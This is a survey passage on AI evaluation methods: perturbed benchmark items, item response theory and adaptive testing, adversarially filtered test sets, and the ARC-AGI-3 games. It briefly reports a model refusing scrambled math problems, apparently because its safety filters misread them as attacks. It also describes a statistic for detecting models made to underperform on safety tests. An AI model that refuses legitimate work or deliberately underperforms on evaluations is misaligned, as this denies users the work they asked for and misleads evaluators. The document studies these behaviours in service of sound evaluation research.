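Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) created new ones in the same style. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each was irrelevant and kept 117. In one of these, four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, which does not change any count. A rejected clause gave last month's sale price alongside the current one.

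The test covered GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With all the clauses, the results closely matched Apple's. With only the 117 approved clauses, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. This was true even of GPT-4o, which Apple had also tested, so better models can't fully explain the small drops.

The result is good evidence that ambiguity matters, but using a language model to choose the clauses weakens it. GPT-5.5 may have rejected the clauses that language models find confusing, which would leave an easy test. It kept 12% of the clauses, while a second AI judge kept 36%, and the two agreed only modestly. Some of Apple's published examples also show models making plain errors. One question asks what Liam should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off the current prices. People would be better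 judges of which clauses are fair, and their answers would show how often the clauses mislead them.

### Results on newer models

Changing the numbers in school arithmetic problems no longer lowers scores much, as Cheng and colleagues showed with new versions of GSM8K, but their changes did lower scores on the harder AIME problems.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) kept the AIME problems and their numbers intact but scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo the change where necessary. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, compared with 47% and 53% for two smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled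 text as an attack.

These drops measure skill at unscrambling text as well as skill at mathematics. Gemini solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid but only 65% when it ran up and down, so it could clearly do the mathematics in many of the problems it failed. The researchers call the unscrambling trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they did not test any people.

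Random changes may also miss a model's worst failures. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the names and numbers that would make a question template hardest for a model. They changed one slot at a time and favoured variants on which the model's internal activity looked least like its activity during correct answers to the same template. The resulting drops in performance were up to five times as large as with random variants. The tested models were older open ones such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This kind of search shows how badly a model can fail, but gives little evidence of how often a user would meet such a failure.

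In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 54 tasks on complete software projects from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They rewrote the surrounding code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. They tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, in two harnesses. Each combination of model and harness attempted every original task 20 times and 20 different variants of each task once.

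The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and six of the drops were significant. The average drop was about 2 points. The largest was 6.7 points, about two-thirds of which came from three tasks. The harness mattered as much as the model. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in one harness and 5.2 in the other. The changes also made the work up to 23% more expensive, so tasks can take more effort even when the success rate barely changes. In one case, MiniMax M2.5 found the alterations in the project's history and undid them all before fixing the bug.

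*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports a much larger drop on another programming test, in which models had to predict what 684 programs would do with a given input. GPT-5.2 was right for 99% of the published inputs but did almost 20 points worse on new ones. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new inputs, so they can't simply have been too hard or wrongly marked. GPT-5.2 may have remembered the published cases, or it may have struggled with some feature of the new inputs that Gemini handled well.

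*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the right option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". On 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, fell the least. But the change may make the questions harder for doctors too, because they can no longer recognise the right answer and have to rule out every other option.

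The drops have shrunk to almost nothing on easy arithmetic and are usually small for strong models working on software projects. Each study changes its items differently, so the rate of shrinkage elsewhere is harder to judge. The studies also don't cover the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Controls for a fair comparison

The most common objection to a perturbed test is that the new items are harder, ambiguous or wrong. Researchers can answer it by checking the items before they test any models. A template should be able to produce the original question, and the numbers in new versions should be about as large as those in the original. Someone who knows the subject should confirm the answers. Bedi and colleagues altered 100 questions but kept only 68 after a clinician reviewed them. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under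 Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses a language model to check that each altered text still implies the original. This is cheaper than expert review, but the checker may misread the same sentences as the models under test.

Another objection is that people also do worse on some variants. Neither side in the GSM-Symbolic dispute measured this. The blog post pointed out that people make slips when the numbers change, and Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that such slips must be very rare in school arithmetic. Researchers could settle this by giving some people the original items and others the variants, so that nobody sees both versions of a question. If people fall from 90% to 84% and a model falls from 90% to 78%, only about 6 of the model's 12 points need an explanation specific to the model. The makers of GSM1k ran a similar check with timed volunteers.

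Researchers can also create a false drop by altering only items that the model has already solved. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) starts from medical questions that the model has answered correctly, so its score on the originals is 100% by design. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any item on any attempt. If researchers keep only the items it solves the first time and give it those items again unchanged, it will score about 80%, which looks like a 20-point drop. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts "flips", in which a model solves the original but fails the variant. Some flips would occur by chance, so researchers should also count cases where it fails the original but solves the variant. Mahmud and colleagues chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved, but avoided the false drop by running the originals another 20 times.

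A developer can train a model on a published template. Mondorf and colleagues found that training on variants made models more robust, and that difficult variants helped more consistently than easy ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause. It improved slightly on new questions of that kind but got worse at questions with two extra clauses. A higher score on the kind of variant a model was trained on may therefore not carry over to other kinds.

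*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) addresses this problem by generating a new version of the software project for every test run, so a model can't have memorised that version. But a developer who has the generating program can produce thousands more versions for training. An evaluator also needs to keep some templates and some kinds of change secret to find out whether a model has learned the ability or only how to handle the generating program's changes.

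## Tests that adapt to the system being tested

Most of the tests described so far give every system the same items, whatever it answers. In an adaptive test, what comes next depends on earlier answers. People use the name for three quite different procedures. An evaluator can match each item to the ability a system has shown so far, which saves items. Test writers can keep only the questions that current models fail, which leaves room for progress. Or a system can play a game in which every move changes what it sees next. (Adaptive overfitting is a different use of the word, because there the developer adapts to a test that stays the same.)

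### Choosing the next item by estimated ability

An evaluator learns little from an item that a system is almost certain to solve or almost certain to fail. Educational testers avoid such items with item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its two-parameter model gives the chance that a system solves an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(*θ* − *b*)])

Here *θ* is the system's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. Testers estimate *a* and *b* from the answers of earlier systems, a step called calibration. An item's information, or how much it sharpens the estimate of *θ*, is

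*I* = *a*²P(1 − P)

This is highest when P is one half, so the most useful items are those a system has an even chance of solving. Discrimination matters even more, since doubling *a* quadruples the peak.

Suppose an evaluator has five calibrated items and assumes before the test that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate of *θ* therefore starts at 0.

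| Item | *a* | *b* | Information at *θ* = 0 | At *θ* = 0.49 | At *θ* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 1.5 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 1.5 | 0 | **0.56** | used | used |
| Hard | 1.5 | 1 | 0.34 | **0.49** | used |
| Fairly hard | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.36 | **0.35** |
| Medium but erratic | 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

1. At *θ* = 0 the medium item carries the most information, so the system gets that one and solves it. The most probable ability is now 0.49.
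2. The hard item is now the most informative. The system fails it, and the estimate drops to 0.25.
3. The fairly hard item comes next, and the process continues until the evaluator has used a set number of items or the estimate is precise enough.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard error of the estimate as roughly 1/√(Σ*I*), where Σ*I* is the total information from the items used. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 requires about 45 items as informative as the medium item was at the start, or about 250 as uninformative as the very easy one.

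### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this procedure to six popular benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They calibrated the items on the results of 102 language models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points in each model's training, which let them see whether scores rose steadily as a model learned.

To separate the effect of the ability scale from the effect of choosing items, they compared three methods. The rank error in the table is the average number of places between a model's predicted rank and its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Fluctuation is how much the score varies from one training checkpoint to the next, relative to its overall change.

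| Measure and number of items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability estimate | Adaptive items, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error, 50 items | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Rank error, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation, 50 items | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Fluctuation, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

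On both measures, 50 adaptively chosen items did better than 500 random ones scored by accuracy. On MMLU, the method did better with a fiftieth of the items. Most of the reduction in rank error came from using the ability scale, while most of the gain in steadiness came from choosing the items adaptively.

The method also picked fewer mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 of them on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Strong models often fail a mislabelled question that weak ones pass by luck, so it gets a low *a* and the program rarely picks it. But a faulty question that only contaminated models solve could look highly informative.

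Choosing questions adaptively can also delay saturation. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag hardly changed, but its estimated ability kept rising.

Hofmann and colleagues describe the lower rank error as higher validity, but it shows only that one benchmark predicts another. If skill at multiple-choice questions raises scores on both, they can rank models similarly without measuring knowledge. The results also come from models in training, the largest with 65 billion parameters, rather than from finished leading systems.

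### What calibration assumes about past systems

The accuracy of *a* and *b* depends on the sample of systems used to estimate them. Examinations for people draw on thousands of test-takers, while an AI benchmark may have results from a few dozen models. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate the values well.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured the problem on tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked those items in the other. On two of the benchmarks, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination, because many had looked good by luck. Adding an assumption that extreme values are unlikely raised these figures to 68% and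 76%. With that correction, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the full score on several benchmarks.

A larger sample of systems doesn't help if the new system is better than all of them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no earlier model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model quickly reaches those items, and the test then can't distinguish the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones.

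Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, found a similar weakness in 11 methods that estimate a full benchmark score from at most 50 items. When the new models resembled the old ones, the better methods had around 40% less error than a plain random sample. When the new models were stronger, none of the existing methods consistently beat the random sample. The researchers' own new method did, but only modestly. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports much the same result from calibrating on weaker models and testing on the top 30%.

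The methods in these studies give every model the same short list of items, so the studies didn't test adaptive item choice. But adaptive tests rely on the same kind of information from past models, and that information is least reliable when a company launches its best model yet.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes a fix for cases where a new model's estimate falls outside the calibrated range. The evaluator searches for new items near the limit of the model's ability and runs them on a panel of older models whose abilities are known. The evaluator then uses the panel's answers to place the new items on the old scale. This requires extra runs of every panel model, and it would still fail if the new items were so hard that no panel model solved any of them.

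### Systems with unusual strengths

The two-parameter model also assumes that a single ability explains a system's answers and that, for a system of given ability, success on one item doesn't affect the chance of success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that the independence assumption can be doubtful for AI benchmarks. DROP is one example, because it has clusters of related questions.

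A system that reasons well but knows little violates the assumption that performance depends on a single ability. Its score would depend on the mix of items, as ordinary accuracy does, but in an adaptive test that mix can differ from one system to the next.

This is a practical problem. Across the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, a single factor explained 47% of the variation between AI models, and three factors together explained 77%. Hofmann and colleagues found that statistical models with several abilities did worse than a separate single-ability model for each benchmark.

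Evaluators can at least flag unusual results with a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a system's pattern of answers is for its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to look for models they had instructed to be extra cautious on part of a safety test, which distorts the score. It caught at least 80% of them, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A flag shows only that the pattern is unusual, which could be due to memorised answers, deliberate underperformance or a real but uncommon mix of skills.

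Memorised answers are a particular risk in adaptive tests, because a model that recalls the answer to a hard item gets a higher estimate and then receives more hard items. Adaptive tests also reuse their best items often. In Hofmann and colleagues' version, every model starts with the same item. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reduces this repetition by choosing at random among the five most informative items. This keeps a secret set of items useful for longer, but it doesn't help if the items are already public.

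### Writing items that current models fail

Choosing items well can't make a test harder than its hardest items. Dynabench, a web platform that researchers at Facebook and several universities launched in the early 2020s, tried to keep producing harder ones. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe how it worked:

1. The organisers put one or more of the best current models online as targets.
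2. People wrote items and saw at once whether a target got them wrong.
3. Other people checked that the items which fooled the model had the right answers.
4. The organisers added the items to the benchmark and trained a stronger model on them, which could become the target in the next round.

One of the tasks was to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. Models that scored over 90% on older tests of this skill scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds. Across the platform's first four tasks, the target model gave confirmed wrong answers to between 33% and 44% of the collected items.

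Later rounds are harder for the writers too. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), researchers ran 20 rounds, and writers fooled the model less often as it improved. Their success rate stayed about the same against a model that never changed. An item for the passage task already cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents for items in older datasets.

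Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a simpler form of the idea to build Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. They rejected questions that leading models answered correctly and sent the rest to two stages of human review. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, according to the University of Sydney (2026). At release in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%, while models scored over 90% on other popular tests.

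The filter partly explains those low scores. A test made of questions that the leading models had just failed would give those models low scores however capable they were. The test did leave room for improvement, and later models have scored much higher.

### The penalty for the model in the loop

Filtering distorts comparisons between models as well as their scores. Suppose models X and Y try 100 candidate questions. Both solve the same 50, X alone solves 10, Y alone solves 10, and neither solves the other 30, so each scores 60%. The test's maker then keeps only the 40 questions that X failed. On those, X scores 0% and Y scores 25%. If the maker had filtered with Y instead, X would lead by the same margin.

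Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four datasets. They used each model in turn as the filter. They trained simple classifiers on that model's internal representation of the text, removed the items that these classifiers usually answered correctly, and tested all 18 models on the rest.

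Filtering made the tests harder for every model. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. In nearly every case, though, the model used for filtering dropped several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model was used for filtering.

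Some of that reshuffling was probably noise. When all the scores are between 35% and 45% on a three-way choice, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On the two datasets where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to beat weaker ones. The filtering model's fall is harder to explain by chance, because it happened repeatedly.

There is less evidence on items that people write to fool a model. On the second and third rounds of the passage task, the target model, RoBERTa-Large, scored well below chance, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues had only two target models to examine, so they drew no firm conclusion about this kind of test.

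The penalty gives a test's maker an easy way to favour its own system. A company that discards the questions its rivals' models solve, but not those its own model solves, will raise its own rank even if every question is fair. Filtering only with its own model puts it at a disadvantage. Kiela and colleagues recommend using several different models as targets, which spreads the penalty, but they concede that nobody can include future models.

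### Filtering for mistakes

A good model can also be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys. If a model solves 90% of the 970 sound questions, the filter keeps the 97 it misses. If the model matches the wrong key on 3 of the 30 faulty questions, the filter keeps the other 27 as well. The share of faulty questions has then risen from 3% to 22%. If the model solved 98% of the sound questions and the same 27 faulty ones remained, the share would be 58%. As models improve, filtering therefore leaves a larger share of faulty questions, unless reviewers catch them.

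Phang and colleagues found signs of this in two of their datasets, where five people had labelled each item. Stronger filters left items on which those people agreed less. Some of these items may have been difficult or ambiguous rather than wrong. Using several models as filters would not remove the problem, because every filter they tried tended to keep items with less agreement.

Humanity's Last Exam had this problem despite its human review. Outside experts estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. Scale AI, one of the test's makers, ran a check and put the error rate at 18%. Question writers can easily make mistakes when the questions are very hard, so the filter may not account for all of these errors.

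In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved that repeated rounds have limits even when every label is right. They assume that each new model still gets a share *ε* of the data wrong, and that people find all of its errors and add them to the next round. A majority vote of the models from three rounds then gets about *ε*² of the data wrong, up to a constant factor. If *ε* is 5%, *ε*² is 0.25%. In the worst case, further rounds bring no more progress, because models lose what they learned in earlier rounds. Real rounds can do better, as in the 20-round experiment, where results levelled off only towards the end. But Shirali and colleagues also showed that when some labels are wrong, the collected items concentrate on the mislabelled ones.

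### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 gives a system a game to play instead of a question to answer. The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The screen changes only when the system acts, so fast reactions don't matter. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, reports that the test's designers built 135 such games without letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games.

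In one game, for example, the player has to work out that one key turns a container, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner. Every game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine the rules the player has discovered so far.

The score compares the system's number of actions with that of people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, it is

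*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is now the number of actions the system took. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game.

Suppose the human baselines for the first three levels are 20, 30 and 40 actions. A system completes them in 20, 60 and 80 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, so its score for the game is

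(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

The system would have scored 60% on a test that counted only completed levels. The formula heavily penalises systems that try moves at random until something works.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers accepted it if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, so matching it means doing as well as a typical successful player. The baseline leaves out people who gave up or got stuck, which helps explain why OpenAI put the average tester's score on the public games at only 48%.

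### What a game adds to a list of questions

These games test exploration and goal-setting, which a list of questions leaves out. An ordinary question supplies the relevant facts and states what counts as an answer, but in the games a system has to discover both by choosing which experiments to make. Memorised answers are also less useful, because the right move depends on the current state of the game.

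The record of a game can show how a system went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two models that both scored under 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In the painting game, Opus learned within six moves what both keys did, but never combined the two facts.

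In another game, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The first level could be cleared despite this error, but the second required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered. Someone counting only correct results would have taken the first level as evidence that Opus understood the game. These findings depend partly on judgement, because AI systems first analysed the replays before a person checked the analysis, and GPT-5.5's explanations came from a special run outside the official test.

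The games may partly measure visual and spatial skill. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The comparison is rough, because the text versions could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly, the public games are easier than the private ones, and clearing a level is a lower standard than clearing it efficiently. It still suggests that a low score didn't always mean a model was unable to discover rules.

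The designers took precautions against training for the test, because developers' models appeared to have overfitted to the first two ARC-AGI tests. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the private ones use many different mechanics. A developer can still commission or generate thousands of similar games, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that training on them could raise scores without improving performance elsewhere.

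### What ARC Prize concludes from saturation

Scores rose from under 1% in March 2026 to nearly 100% in September, though they depended heavily on the choice of harness. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort in the harness that keeps its reasoning, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, but reported that it had been wrong.

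The result is strong evidence that the model can learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games quickly. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. A move always has the same effect in the same situation, and every game can be won, but someone starting a business or a research project can't count on either.

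The score also measures efficiency only in actions, not in how long a system thinks between moves. GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### What each procedure fixes

| Problem | Choosing items by ability | Keeping items that models fail | ARC-AGI-3's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted items | Skips items that are far too easy or too hard | Removes items that the models in the loop solve | Keeps easy opening levels on purpose, but gives them little weight |
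| Saturation | Delays it until systems outgrow the hardest items | Lowers scores until new models catch up | Left plenty of room at first, but leading scores neared 100% within about six months |
| Memorised answers | Gives no protection if the items are public | Starts with new items, which can leak later | Keeps most games private, though developers can train on similar ones |
| Validity | Depends on the original items | Can get worse, because faulty and disputed items survive | Covers exploration, but only in small closed worlds |
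| The maker's interests | The maker chooses the items and the calibration models | The maker also chooses which models to filter against | The maker chooses the games, the human baseline and the harness |

A maker could combine these procedures by collecting new items that several models fail, having experts check them, calibrating them on a wide range of systems and then choosing among them adaptively. This would reduce wasted items and delay saturation. It would not show that the items represent the ability the maker claims to measure, and a company could follow every step correctly with tasks that favour its own product.

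Outsiders could correct for some of these choices if test makers disclosed them. If the maker of a filtered test names the models used to filter the questions, readers can leave those models out of the ranking. For an adaptive test, the maker can publish the calibration models and each system's answers, so that others can re-estimate the systems' abilities with one company's models left out. If a system leads only when its own maker's models set the difficulty scale, its claim to first place is much weaker.
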